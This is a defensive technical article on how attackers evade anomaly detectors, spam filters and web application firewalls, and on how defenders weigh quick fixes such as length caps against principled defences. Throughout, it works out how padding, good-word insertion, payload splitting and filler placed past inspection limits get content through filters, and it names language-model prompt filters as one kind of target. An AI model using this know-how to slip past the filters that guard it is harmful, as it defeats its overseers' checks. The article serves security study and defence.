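# Quick fixes and principled defences for text and payload classifiers under evasion

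## How text and payload classifiers work and how they are evaded

A text or payload classifier computes a score from a piece of content and blocks the content or raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Spam filters do this with email, and prompt filters do it with the text people send to a language model. Intrusion detectors do it with network traffic, often by reading the payload, which is the content of a packet or request rather than its addressing headers. Security researchers use the term "evasion" for changing a malicious input at detection time so that it passes the classifier and still does its work. An attacker can keep rewriting the input until it gets through.

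When defenders notice that an attacker has evaded a detector, they usually patch it first, by capping the length of what it accepts, adding features, or hiding some part of the method. The alternative is to redesign the detector so that its resistance no longer depends on which trick the attacker used. A redesign takes longer and may block more harmless traffic, so it is not obvious which is the better use of the defender's time. The choice depends largely on why the score failed, and the reasons are mostly simple arithmetic.

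### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An anomaly detector learns only from normal input. It gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how far the input departs from the model of normality, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A two-class classifier learns what separates two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, from labelled examples of each. Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks, so it has some chance of catching one that nobody has seen before. But it reacts to anything unusual, and plenty of unusual traffic is harmless.

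The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises this rate. When traffic is heavy, even a low rate produces many false alarms. Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, recorded the traffic arriving at the web server of Columbia University's computer science department. One 24-hour recording held 199,881 packets with content, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 200 false alarms a day on a single server.

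Normal traffic also changes. When Wang and Stolfo trained their detector on a recording from August 2003 and ran it on one from September, it flagged 2,601 packets, or 1.3%. Some were real attacks, including the Code Red II worm, but many came from PDF files that people were uploading during the student application season. The August recording did not contain such files. A defender who raises the threshold to reduce these false alarms also lets every attacker send packets that differ more from normal traffic without being flagged.

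### A byte profile, and how to match it

Wang and Stolfo called their detector PAYL. It works on the frequencies of single bytes. (A single byte is the simplest case of an n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive bytes, characters or words.) A byte can take 256 values, and for every training payload PAYL works out what fraction of the payload each value makes up. It stores the mean and the standard deviation of each fraction. The score of a new payload is then

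d = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (σᵢ + α), summed over i = 0 to 255

where xᵢ is the relative frequency of byte value i in the new payload, yᵢ is the mean of that frequency in training, σᵢ is its standard deviation, and α is a small smoothing constant. Dividing by σᵢ gives some slack to bytes whose frequency varies a lot in ordinary traffic. The constant α keeps the division possible for a byte that never appeared in training, where σᵢ is zero. Wang and Stolfo set α to 0.001, which makes unseen bytes expensive: one that fills 1% of the new payload adds 10 to the score all by itself. They suggest 256 as a natural threshold, since it allows each byte value to stray by about one standard deviation.

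PAYL keeps a separate profile for each network service, direction of traffic and payload length. It separates lengths because long payloads more often carry pictures or program files, whose bytes are very different from those of a short text request. PAYL merges the profiles of neighbouring lengths when they are similar.

On a public set of recorded attacks from 1999, with the false-positive rate held under 1% for each service, PAYL detected 57 of the 97 attacks it could in principle have detected. It did well on web and file-transfer traffic and worse on email and remote logins. For email and logins, scoring single packets worked better than scoring whole connections. Wang and Stolfo suggest this was probably because ordinary data in the rest of the connection masked the exploit's unusual bytes, although nobody had added the data for that purpose.

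An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose. The score depends on the frequencies of the bytes and not their order, so a payload whose frequencies equal the stored means scores zero whatever it does to the server. The attacker only needs a close match, which padding can provide. Padding is harmless-looking content added to lower the score. If its bytes follow the profile exactly and it makes up a fraction q of the finished payload, every difference |xᵢ − yᵢ| is multiplied by 1 − q, and so is the total. Doubling the payload's length this way halves its score. Because there are separate profiles by length, the attacker has to match the profile for the padded length rather than the original one, but the arithmetic is the same.

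Wang and Stolfo recognised that an attacker might pad a payload to match normal traffic, but argued that PAYL resisted this. They expected that an attacker would not know the target's normal distribution, and would have to watch its traffic for a long time and then work out the padding. Their argument depended on what attackers know, and Fogla, Sharif and colleagues later built attacks that learned the profile and matched it, described in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*.

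### An average, and how to dilute it

Byte frequencies discard the structure of a request. *KIDS* (Keyed Intrusion Detection System; Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) kept some of it by splitting payloads into words, which are runs of bytes or characters between two delimiters. The starting set of delimiters included the space, tab, comma and line break. In a keyed detector such as KIDS, the method is public, but a secret parameter, the key, shapes the model. The key in KIDS is the choice of delimiters, and later researchers showed that an attacker who can probe the detector can recover it.

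During training KIDS counts how often each word occurs and how often each pair of words occurs in succession, which Mrdovic and Drazenovic call a transition. It scores a new payload as follows:

Sw = (1/k) × Σ 1/n(wᵢ)

St = (1/m) × Σ 1/n(tᵢ)

S = Sw × St

Here k is the number of words in the payload, m is the number of transitions, and n(wᵢ) and n(tᵢ) are the number of times the word wᵢ and the transition tᵢ occurred in training. A word that occurred a thousand times adds 0.001 to its sum, and a word that occurred once adds 1. A word or transition that never occurred has no count to divide by, so KIDS gives it the value 2. High scores therefore mean rare content. Mrdovic and Drazenovic point out that the rule also tolerates some attacks in the training data, because a word from a single stray attack has a count of 1 and still looks rare.

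Dividing by k and m lets an attacker lower the score by padding the payload with familiar words. For example, a hypothetical payload of ten words, four unseen in training and six seen a thousand times each, has a word score of (4 × 2 + 6 × 0.001) / 10, or about 0.80. Adding 90 more words seen a thousand times each lowers the score to about 0.08, even though the four unseen words are still there.

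More generally, let T be a threshold on the word score alone, and let e be the average value of each added word. The attacker needs more than

k × (Sw − T) / (T − e)

added words to get below it. With T at 0.1 the invented payload needs 71. The amount of padding grows in proportion to the length of the original payload, and the attacker fails only if familiar words are not familiar enough (e at or above T) or if something limits the length.

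Multiplying the two averages makes evasion harder in one respect, because the padding must now contain familiar transitions as well as familiar words. But an attacker who copies whole stretches of a normal request gets both. In the example, each average then falls by a factor of about ten, so their product falls by a factor of about a hundred.

### A sum, and how to offset it

Many spam filters add up weights without dividing by anything. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined two of them in 2005. One was the naive Bayes filter, at that time the most popular kind. It treats the words of a message as if they occurred independently of one another, and its score is

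log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

P(spam) and P(legit) are the shares of spam and legitimate mail in the training data. Xᵢ is a message feature, usually the presence of a particular word, and P(Xᵢ | spam) is the probability of that feature in spam. A word that is twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, and a word that is half as common has a weight of about −0.7. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The other filter was a maximum entropy model, better known as logistic regression. It also sums weights and compares the total with a threshold, but training picks the weights that best predict the labels instead of calculating each one from word frequencies.

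When a classifier sums word weights, a spammer can add words with negative weights, each of which cancels part of the evidence against the message, without changing the sales pitch. Lowd and Meek call this a good-word attack. Adding neutral words doesn't change the sum because their weights are zero.

They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of that month. They set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 10%, which is high, and attributed some of it to users' labelling mistakes. A brief trial at 5% produced filters that were easier to attack. To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

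Lowd and Meek first considered how a spammer could find such words without any contact with the filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, they suggest because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words worked, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. The best method ranked words by how frequent they were in ordinary English text compared with a public archive of spam, which approximated the filter's training.

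The spammer can then send queries, which are inputs chosen to learn from the detector's response. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time, querying after each change, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie close to the threshold, on either side of it. Next, the spammer tests each dictionary word by adding it alone to the version that the filter only just blocks. A word is good if the message now passes. A longer search also ranks the good words by adding each one to the message with a spammy word and checking which of the two outweighs the other.

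The table shows how many added words get half of the blocked spam through. The ranges in the first two rows come from four collections of English text.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in English, no queries | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in English and rare in spam, no queries | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
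| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on the target. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to beat with queries because it relied on some very large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still weaker than naive Bayes under attack. An even stronger penalty would have reduced accuracy on ordinary mail. The exact counts are specific to these two filters and to mail from 2004,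 but the same mechanism is present in any detector that adds up weights the attacker can influence.

Lowd and Meek also considered the obvious defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can search the web for real paragraphs with many of the words that help spam pass. It could give random wrong answers to confuse a spammer probing it for such words, but the spammer can repeat each query and average out the errors, and the wrong answers would also affect ordinary mail. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. Adding up to 100 words per message got between 63% and nearly 100% of previously blocked spam past the filters before retraining, but no more than 0.15% past any filter afterwards.

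That is a striking recovery, and I would not lean on it too heavily.

They chose the weight for the new training messages based on performance on the test data, which biases the results in the retrained filter's favour. They don't describe a new search for good words against the retrained filter. They say they assume, and hope, that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

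### What a threat model has to state

Each of these attacks presupposes an attacker of a certain kind. The spammer who works from English word lists needs no contact with the filter, while the one who needs only nine words has sent it tens of thousands of messages. A claim that a detector is secure means little until it says which of them the defender has in mind. A threat model supplies this. It has four parts:

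- The attacker's goal. A spammer wants spam delivered, and may not mind which spam. An unscrupulous merchant may want a detector to block a competitor's customers.
- The attacker's knowledge, which may cover the scoring method, the training data, the features or the threshold.
- The attacker's access. Some attackers can send queries and see the verdicts, some can influence the training data, and some can do neither.
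- The changes open to the attacker. A good-word attack only adds words. An attack on a server has to keep whatever bytes make the exploit work.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a way of sorting attacks on learning systems that fits these parts well, and they developed it further in *The security of machine learning* (2010). They sort attacks by three properties. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the detector already makes. It violates integrity if it gets harmful input through, and availability if it stops the system from serving legitimate users, usually by causing false positives. It can also be targeted at one particular input or indiscriminate, though they treat this property as a spectrum. The combinations give eight classes. Good-word attacks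 and attacks that match PAYL's profile are both exploratory attacks on integrity.

Both papers tend to make pessimistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. The 2006 paper treats the learning algorithm as common knowledge, which is standard security practice. The 2010 paper adds that attackers often know something about the training data too, and that defenders should err on the side of overestimating the attacker. It also describes the contest as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning method and the attacker then chooses inputs using whatever information is available about the resulting classifier. Because the attacker moves second, there is good reason to expect an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

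Causative attacks, or poisoning, change the detector by planting examples in its training data, while exploratory attacks, or evasion, change only the input. As an example of poisoning, Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages that use the same words in another order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless version, it may later let the advertisement through.

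Defenders have to distinguish evasion from poisoning because a remedy for evasion can make poisoning possible. Retraining, for example, works against good words because the filter learns that spammers now use them, but legitimate correspondents use them too. A spammer who knows that the filter will train on their messages can fill them with ordinary vocabulary and cause it to block ordinary mail. In the terms of Barreno and colleagues, retraining counters an exploratory attack on integrity but exposes the filter to a causative attack on availability.

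### Ad hoc countermeasures and principled defences

An ad hoc countermeasure is a fix aimed at one observed attack, with no claim about other attacks. A principled defence is a design whose resistance follows from stated assumptions about what the attacker can know and change. Either may work better in practice, since an ad hoc fix may stop every attack that a small site ever receives, and a principled defence may rest on a false assumption.

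Quick fixes and principled defences differ by degree. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two early proposals against poisoning with common words. One was to ignore common words when classifying a message. The other was to move a word's spam probability towards the neutral value of 0.5 if an attacker could easily guess that the word belonged to the recipient's vocabulary. Both respond to the same observed attack, but the second is closer to a principled defence because it rests on an assumption about what attackers can guess. It still doesn't quantify how much harm an attacker could do.

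Penalising large weights goes a little further, because it forces every good-word attack to add more words, including attacks that use words nobody has tried yet. Lowd and Meek's figures even allow a small proof. The median blocked spam scores 1 above the threshold on their scale, and no feature of the naive Bayes filter has a weight below −0.1329. Adding seven words can therefore lower the score by at most 0.93, so the filter still blocks the message. This holds for any seven words, even if the attacker knows every weight. Such a proof, that no change within a defined set can alter the detector's decision on an input, is called a certified guarantee. For the maximum entropy filter, whose lowest weight is −0.6346, the same reasoning guarantees the decision against only one added word.

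The proof is sound, but it gives little protection because a spammer can add more than seven words, and 29 well-chosen ones are enough to evade the filter. It also covers only added words, so it doesn't apply when a spammer writes "vi@gra" to remove a word that the filter associates with spam. A defender could lower the weights further and prove a stronger guarantee, but the filter would then miss more ordinary spam. More generally, Barreno and colleagues expect that changes that make a learning algorithm more robust in the worst case will usually make it less effective on average.

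## Capping the length of words and payloads

A defender who discovers a padding attack will often try a length cap, which is an upper limit on the size of a word, payload or text that the detector accepts or reads. The cap limits how much padding an attacker can add. The invented payload in the previous section needed 71 familiar words to get below the threshold, so the attack would fail if the detector accepted only 50 words. Many products already have a setting for this, so a cap is quick to apply.

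But people use the same name for three measures that work quite differently:

- Rejecting over-long inputs. The detector blocks any payload longer than the cap, or raises an alarm. This limits how much padding fits into one payload. It also blocks harmless long inputs, and the attacker can still send several short payloads.
- Reading only the first part of an input. The detector scores the beginning and lets the rest through unread, which keeps processing time and memory under control. It makes padding easier, because an attacker can put filler first and the attack after it.
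- Cutting long words into pieces. The detector accepts the whole input but ends a word after a fixed number of bytes and starts a new one. A long run of unfamiliar bytes then counts as many unfamiliar words instead of one. This does not limit how many short, familiar words an attacker can add.

Length can also count toward the score instead of acting as a hard limit. Researchers have proposed length caps to counter attacks that recover the KIDS key.

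### Rejecting long payloads

The KIDS score multiplies the average rarity of a payload's words by the average rarity of its transitions, so the effect of a cap is easy to calculate. In this illustrative example, a payload contains three adjacent words that never occurred in training. Each unseen word or transition has a rarity of 2, while each common one occurred 1,000 times in training and has a rarity of 0.001. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.2.

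Without padding, the three words have a word score of 2 and a transition score of 2, for a total of 4. The attacker then surrounds them with 57 common words. The padded text has four unseen transitions: two between the attack words, one leading into them and one leading out.

Sw = (3 × 2 + 57 × 0.001) / 60 ≈ 0.101

St = (4 × 2 + 55 × 0.001) / 59 ≈ 0.137

S = Sw × St ≈ 0.014

The payload passes easily. If the detector rejects anything longer than 15 words, the attacker has room for only 12 common words:

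Sw = (3 × 2 + 12 × 0.001) / 15 ≈ 0.401

St = (4 × 2 + 10 × 0.001) / 14 ≈ 0.572

S = Sw × St ≈ 0.23

This is above the threshold, so the cap has stopped the attack, but the margin is small. If the attacker moves the three words to the end of the payload, no transition leads out of them, and the score falls to 0.17. The attacker can also split the three words among three payloads, each with 14 common words, and each payload scores about 0.04.

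| What the attacker sends | Words per payload | Score | Alarm above 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unseen words alone | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| The same words in the middle of 57 common words | 60 | 0.014 | No |
| In the middle of 12 common words | 15 | 0.23 | Yes |
| After 12 common words | 15 | 0.17 | No |
| One unseen word in the middle of each of three payloads | 15 | 0.04 each | No |

A threshold of 0.2 is strict for this kind of detector. In *NIDS Based on Payload Word Frequencies and Anomaly of Transitions*, Mrdovic and Perunicic described a close relative of KIDS that calculates the same score with a fixed set of 20 delimiters. They tried thresholds from 0.2 to 2.0 on traffic from a university web server. At 1.0, the detector caught all 200 packets from 18 attacks and raised 12 false alarms a day. Putting five common words around the three unseen ones would lower the score from 4 to about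 0.86, which is below that threshold, and even a cap of eight words would not prevent this.

Mrdovic and Perunicic concluded that their method resists padding, but they did not report testing this. They argued that common words add almost nothing to the score. This is true of the sum, but the method divides the sum by the number of words, so adding common words can lower the score. They accepted that an attacker could add common words but expected common transitions to be much harder to add. However, an attacker can add both by copying part of a normal request.

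### When dividing the attack works

Splitting an attack across several payloads helps the attacker only if the detector scores each payload separately, as Mrdovic and Perunicic's detector did with packets. The server must also be able to reassemble the parts. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, allows this because the sender chooses where to split the data into packets and the receiving computer joins them in order. The attack still fails if the padding breaks the exploit or another control blocks the extra packets.

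The attacker can split the attack words across packets even if the exploit only works when the three unseen words are adjacent. The first packet can contain 14 common words followed by the first unseen word, and the next can begin with the other two, followed by 13 common words. The packets score about 0.02 and 0.08, and the three words are adjacent once the server joins the packets.

A defender can respond by joining the packets before scoring them. An attacker then gains nothing by choosing where a packet ends. But the joined text is much longer than one packet, so the cap has to be higher, which leaves more room for padding.

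Another option is to join the packets, score every run of 15 consecutive words, and use the highest score as the result. The detector would then not need to reject long inputs, and common words outside the run would no longer dilute the attack. In the example, the run with the three unseen words in the middle would score 0.23 however long the whole text was. But three unseen words in a row in a harmless request would get the same score, and an attacker whose exploit works with the unseen words far apart would still get through.

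### Choosing a cap

A 15-word cap is useful for showing the arithmetic but is far too low for a real web server. Under Mrdovic and Perunicic's rules, which ignore words shorter than three bytes, the typical User-Agent header from Chrome on Windows contains 14 words. A simple request line, such as "GET /index.html HTTP/1.1", adds four. The total of 18 exceeds the cap even without the Host header or any cookies.

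Defenders should therefore start from the lengths of harmless inputs. They should record these at the point where the cap will apply, and measure length in the unit that the cap uses. If F(L) is the share of harmless inputs with length L or less, and N is the number of harmless inputs a day, then a cap at L will reject

N × (1 − F(L))

harmless inputs a day. For example, on a hypothetical site with 50,000 harmless requests a day, a cap at the 99.9th percentile of length would reject about 50 of them, and a cap at the 99.99th percentile about 5. Some of these requests may already raise an alarm because of their score. To find out how many false alarms the cap adds, the defender should count only the harmless requests that are over the cap and below the score threshold.

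Estimating how often harmless requests exceed a high cap takes a lot of data. If none of 10,000 recorded harmless requests exceeds the cap, the true share that do could still be about 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. On the hypothetical site, that would be 15 rejections a day. The calculation assumes that requests are independent and that future traffic will resemble the recording, which is not always true. For example, a cap based on Wang and Stolfo's August recording could have blocked the PDF files that applicants uploaded in September.

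A single cap for a whole site is usually a poor compromise, because a login form and a document upload page receive very different inputs. Separate caps let the defender be strict with the login form without blocking uploads. Counting the people affected as well as the rejected requests is also useful, because fifty rejections might be fifty people who each had to try again, or one person who could not submit a document at all.

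The defender then has to check whether a cap that harmless traffic can tolerate would do anything to the attack. For u adjacent unseen words in the middle of a payload of k words, when everything else is very common, the KIDS score is approximately

S ≈ 4u(u + 1) / (k(k − 1))

With a cap of 200 words and a threshold of 0.2, up to 44 adjacent unseen words would pass, or 704 bytes of unfamiliar content if each word is 16 bytes long. This cap would stop an attacker from hiding several kilobytes of exploit code in one packet, but it would not stop the three-word attack. A cap low enough to do that would prevent ordinary browsers from using the site.

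AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends testing a size rule for its firewall in a non-production environment before the rule blocks anyone. Testers set the rule to Count, which records matches without blocking them, and read the results from metrics or logs. The count will be realistic only if the test requests have the same lengths as real ones, so defenders should replay recorded traffic in the test environment or run the rule in Count mode on live traffic afterwards. They also need to inspect a sample of the matches, because some of the long requests may be attacks.

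### Limits on the length of words

KIDS limits words to 3 to 16 bytes to keep the model small, and does not present the limit as a security measure. Mrdovic and Perunicic used the same limit and gave the same reason. Their detector learned about 33,000 words from 96 hours of traffic, so a full table of transitions between them would have had more than a billion entries. They reduced the table further by keeping only transitions between words that appeared more than ten times, which were about a tenth of the total.

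The upper limit has some security value, though that was not its purpose. Suppose an attacker encodes 160 bytes of exploit code with no delimiters. Without a limit, the detector treats the code as one unseen word. Placed among 57 common words, as in the earlier example, it would score about 0.0025. If the detector cuts it into ten 16-byte words, the score rises to about 0.10. This is still below the 0.2 threshold, so the attack passes, but by a much smaller margin. The same rule cuts up harmless strings, such as the long random identifiers that websites store in cookies, and those pieces will usually be unseen words too.

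The lower limit is harder to justify. Mrdovic and Perunicic ignored words shorter than 3 bytes because they thought such words were unlikely to be an important part of an attack. This may be reasonable for exploit code, which often stops working if someone inserts spaces into it, but much less so for text that a person will read.

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, ignored words of fewer than three characters. One of its developers, Skip Montanaro, described an email in which the sender had put spaces between the letters of every word. The filter found no clues in the body, and the headers did not contain enough evidence to move the email out of the "unsure" category. Montanaro started work on a patch, and Stone (2003) replied in *full o' spaces*, suggesting a clue for excessive white space or for many single-character words.

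SpamBayes discards nearly all the content of a long word, whereas KIDS would keep it in pieces. According to Peters (2002), in *spambayes tokenizer.py,1.1,1.2*, SpamBayes replaced any word of more than 12 characters with a summary token. (A token is the unit that the filter counts, usually a word.) The summary keeps only the word's first letter and its length, rounded down to a multiple of ten.

One user wondered why the filter had not listed "VIRMMK100NTS" as a clue, since he considered it the strongest indication that the message was spam. Peters (2003), in *Is max token length really 12*, explained that the word came at the end of a sentence and the filter counted the full stop as a 13th character, so it recorded "skip:v 10" instead. Nobody had done this to evade the filter, but a spammer could do it deliberately by adding punctuation to incriminating words. The filter would also record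 "videoconferencing" as "skip:v 10", so it can learn only one spam probability for both words.

Peters tested the limits, and the results explain why he kept them. Lowering the maximum to 11 made the filter miss slightly more spam in 12 of 20 comparisons and slightly less in only one. Raising it to 13 made no significant difference but enlarged the database. Removing the minimum led to more missed spam, for reasons he did not investigate, and raising it to 4 increased both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail. In *options.skip_max_word_size*, Peters (2002) later compared maximums of 12 and 20 on 20,000 legitimate messages and 14,000 spam messages. With either maximum, the filter blocked two legitimate messages and missed no spam. The higher maximum reduced the number of unsure messages from 103 to 100 and enlarged the stored model by about 8%.

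These are sensible reasons for choosing 12, but they concern accuracy and storage on ordinary mail. None of the tests included a spammer who knew about the limit.

The limit also did not suit everyone's mail. Baxter (2002), in *options.skip_max_word_size*, found that it was discarding words such as "interconnection", which would have helped the filter recognise his legitimate messages, so he raised the maximum to 20. Peters replied that Baxter's results showed far fewer unsure messages but also a large increase in missed spam, and that moving the filter's cut-off might have had the same effect. A defender who changes a cap should also test the old cap with a different cut-off, since that alone may produce most of the apparent improvement.

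Montanaro (2002), in *spambayes Options.py,1.39,1.40*, added an option to turn off the summary tokens because he expected them to penalise people who receive legitimate mail with attachments. Amedee (2007), a user discussing the 12-character limit in *12 char limit on tokens*, thought that a higher limit might work better for someone who receives a lot of mail in German, and that the only way to find out was to try it.

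Other projects nevertheless used similar numbers. A developer of Mozilla's mail filter used the SpamBayes code as a guide and adopted both limits and the summary token, but counted bytes instead of characters. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in UTF-8, the most common encoding for text on the internet, so the limit of 12 would allow a Russian word only six letters. Apache SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, has a default maximum of 15, according to its manual, *Mail SpamAssassin Plugin Bayes*.

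One way to lose less information is to split long words at punctuation. *Very small change for composite word tokenizing* (True, 2003) proposed this for SpamBayes, so that "Very_naughty_bits" would become three ordinary words instead of a summary token. The change would also have separated the full stop from "VIRMMK100NTS", but it would not have helped with long words that contain no punctuation.

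SpamBayes also limits how much of a message counts towards the score. It uses at most 150 tokens from anywhere in the message, choosing those with spam probabilities furthest from the neutral value of 0.5, as Peters (2003) confirmed in *training problem?*. The message under discussion had 684. Filler at the start of an email cannot stop the spam words from being counted, so a spammer would need good words of the kind that Lowd and Meek described. This limit too was set for a practical reason, since a much higher one can cause numerical errors in the calculation.

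### Inspection limits in web application firewalls

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a web application. It has to hold each request in memory during the check, so vendors limit how much it inspects. Most of a long request is usually in its body, which contains form entries or uploaded files.

According to AWS, its firewall inspects only the first 8 KB or 16 KB of a request body, depending on the service it protects. Customers can raise the 16 KB default to 64 KB. When a rule checks all headers, the firewall inspects at most the first 8 KB and the first 200 headers. If it allows a request, the application also receives the content past these limits.

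An attacker can exploit this by putting more than 8 KB of filler at the start of the body. PAYL's attackers had to match a byte profile of normal traffic, but here the filler can be anything that the application accepts and the firewall's rules don't block. Improving the rules doesn't help, because the firewall never applies them to the part of the body that contains the attack.

AWS customers choose what a rule does with an oversize component. There are three settings:

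- Continue applies the rule to the part within the limit and ignores the rest.
- Match treats the request as if it had matched the rule, so a blocking rule will block it.
- No match treats the request as if it had not matched, and the firewall goes on to the next rule.

The console requires customers to choose one. Outside the console, the default is Continue, so a customer who sets up the firewall with a script and overlooks this setting will let uninspected content through.

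To close the gap, AWS recommends a separate rule that blocks any component above the inspection limit. It should run before the other rules that inspect the same component, including those in rule groups that someone else manages. If an application must accept some larger requests, such as document uploads, a narrow rule that allows only those should run first. The firewall still cannot inspect these requests in full, so the application or another tool must check them.

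Customers can also reduce the number of rejected requests by raising the inspection limit where the service allows it, though AWS charges extra for inspecting bodies larger than 16 KB. United Security Providers' *Handling large request and response payloads with OWASP CRS attack detection*, a manual for a different firewall, warns that badly chosen limits can block legitimate requests and that very high ones cause other problems.

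The firewall in Microsoft's Azure cloud has separate settings for the largest request body it accepts and how much of the body it inspects. Microsoft advises administrators to check these settings if the firewall wrongly rejects file uploads for their size or does not inspect requests fully. According to a reply in Microsoft's *WAF error Request body length exceeded the limit*, turning off body inspection also removes the maximum body size, which stops the rejections, but the firewall then checks only the headers, cookies and address of each request.

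With any firewall, defenders should compare three limits: the largest body the firewall accepts, the amount it inspects and the largest body the application accepts. If the inspection limit is lower than the other two, the firewall can pass an attack without inspecting it, and the application will process it. Defenders can prevent this by inspecting more of each body or accepting smaller bodies.

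### The Cloudflare outage of December 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 while it was trying to raise the limit on how much it inspects. A related change caused the outage, not the larger limit itself.

Earlier that week, developers had learned of CVE-2025-55182, a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used technology for building web applications. TechInformed reported that it let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and that the React team had given it the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its firewall then held up to 128 KB of a request body in memory for analysis. To protect as many customers as possible, its engineers began raising this limit to 1 MB, the default in applications built with Next.js, a framework that uses React. A firewall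 that analyses only the first 128 KB of a 1 MB request cannot find an attack that starts after that point.

The engineers introduced the larger buffer gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the new size. Customer traffic did not depend on the tool, so they turned it off through a global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

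Turning off the tool exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles customers' requests. The firewall organises its rules into sets, and a rule with the action "execute" runs another set. The engineers disabled the rule that ran the test set with an emergency switch, which they had used before but never on an "execute" rule. The proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but then tried to read their results, which did not exist. It failed and returned an error page instead of the website.

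The errors began at 08:47 UTC, and the change had reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service recovered at 09:12, after about 25 minutes. The affected customers used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules, and accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served. The newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have the error. Cloudflare said no cyber attack was involved.

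The outage shows that changing a cap can affect tools that nobody thinks of as part of the detector. It does not show that raising an inspection limit is dangerous, and leaving it at 128 KB during an emergency would have had risks too. Defenders should list everything that handles the same input, including test tools and logging, and check that each part supports the new size. They should also introduce supporting changes as gradually as the main one. Cloudflare used its gradual rollout system for the buffer change, but not for the change that failed.

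Two weeks earlier, on 18 November, an unrelated change had also spread through the entire network and caused a longer outage. Cloudflare had started work to prevent a single update from having such wide effects. It believed this work would have limited the December incident, but had not finished it.

Cloudflare planned for its network to return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it, instead of dropping requests, when a configuration file is corrupt or contains a value outside the permitted range. This keeps websites available, but an attack that arrives while scoring is off will get through. A bank may be more willing than a news site to go offline for 25 minutes to avoid that risk, and Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose.

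## Adding features and extra models

A length cap limits what reaches the detector but doesn't change how the detector scores it. A defender can also change the scoring by measuring another feature of each input, so that an attacker who has learned to match one measurement has to match two.

How much a second measurement helps depends on how hard it is for the attacker to get around. Among the inputs that pass the detector and still carry out the attack, the attacker sends whichever is easiest to produce. A new check rules out some of these inputs, so the attack cannot get easier, but it may be no harder than before. A spammer, for example, can easily bring the number of capital letters in a message into the normal range. Someone who wants a server to run foreign code has more trouble evading a detector that looks for machine instructions, because the input has to contain such instructions.

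This reasoning assumes that the detector applies the new check separately and leaves its other thresholds unchanged. In a spam filter that sums weights, a new feature with a negative weight gives the spammer one more way to offset the evidence of spam. A separate check causes its own false alarms, and a defender who loosens the other thresholds to compensate will let some attacks back in.

### Length as a feature

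Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, modelled the values that people send to a web application, such as the contents of a form field. One of their models covered length. It learns the mean μ and the variance σ² of the lengths in training, and for a new value of length l it calculates

P(|x − μ| ≥ |l − μ|) ≤ σ² / (l − μ)²

Here x is the length of a random harmless value. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the probability that a harmless value's length is at least as far from the mean as the new value's length. A low limit makes the new value suspicious. For a field with a mean length of 40 characters and a variance of 100, a 90-character value gives 100 / 50² = 0.04, and a 60-character value gives 100 / 20² = 0.25. A 45-character value gives 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

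The formula is Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. This is useful because the lengths of form entries rarely follow a simple distribution, but it makes the limit very loose. If the lengths were normally distributed, a harmless value would be 50 or more characters from the mean less than once in a million times, while the formula gives a limit of 4 in 100. This looseness helps the attacker. If the detector raises an alarm when the limit falls below p, the longest value that passes has μ + σ/√p characters, which is 90 for p = 0.04 and 140 for p = 0.01.

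The variance matters just as much. In a hypothetical comment box with a mean of 400 characters and a standard deviation of 300, a value of 1,000 characters also gives 0.25, so it is no more suspicious than the 60-character value in the first field. Length is therefore most useful for fields where harmless values vary little in length, such as postcodes and session identifiers.

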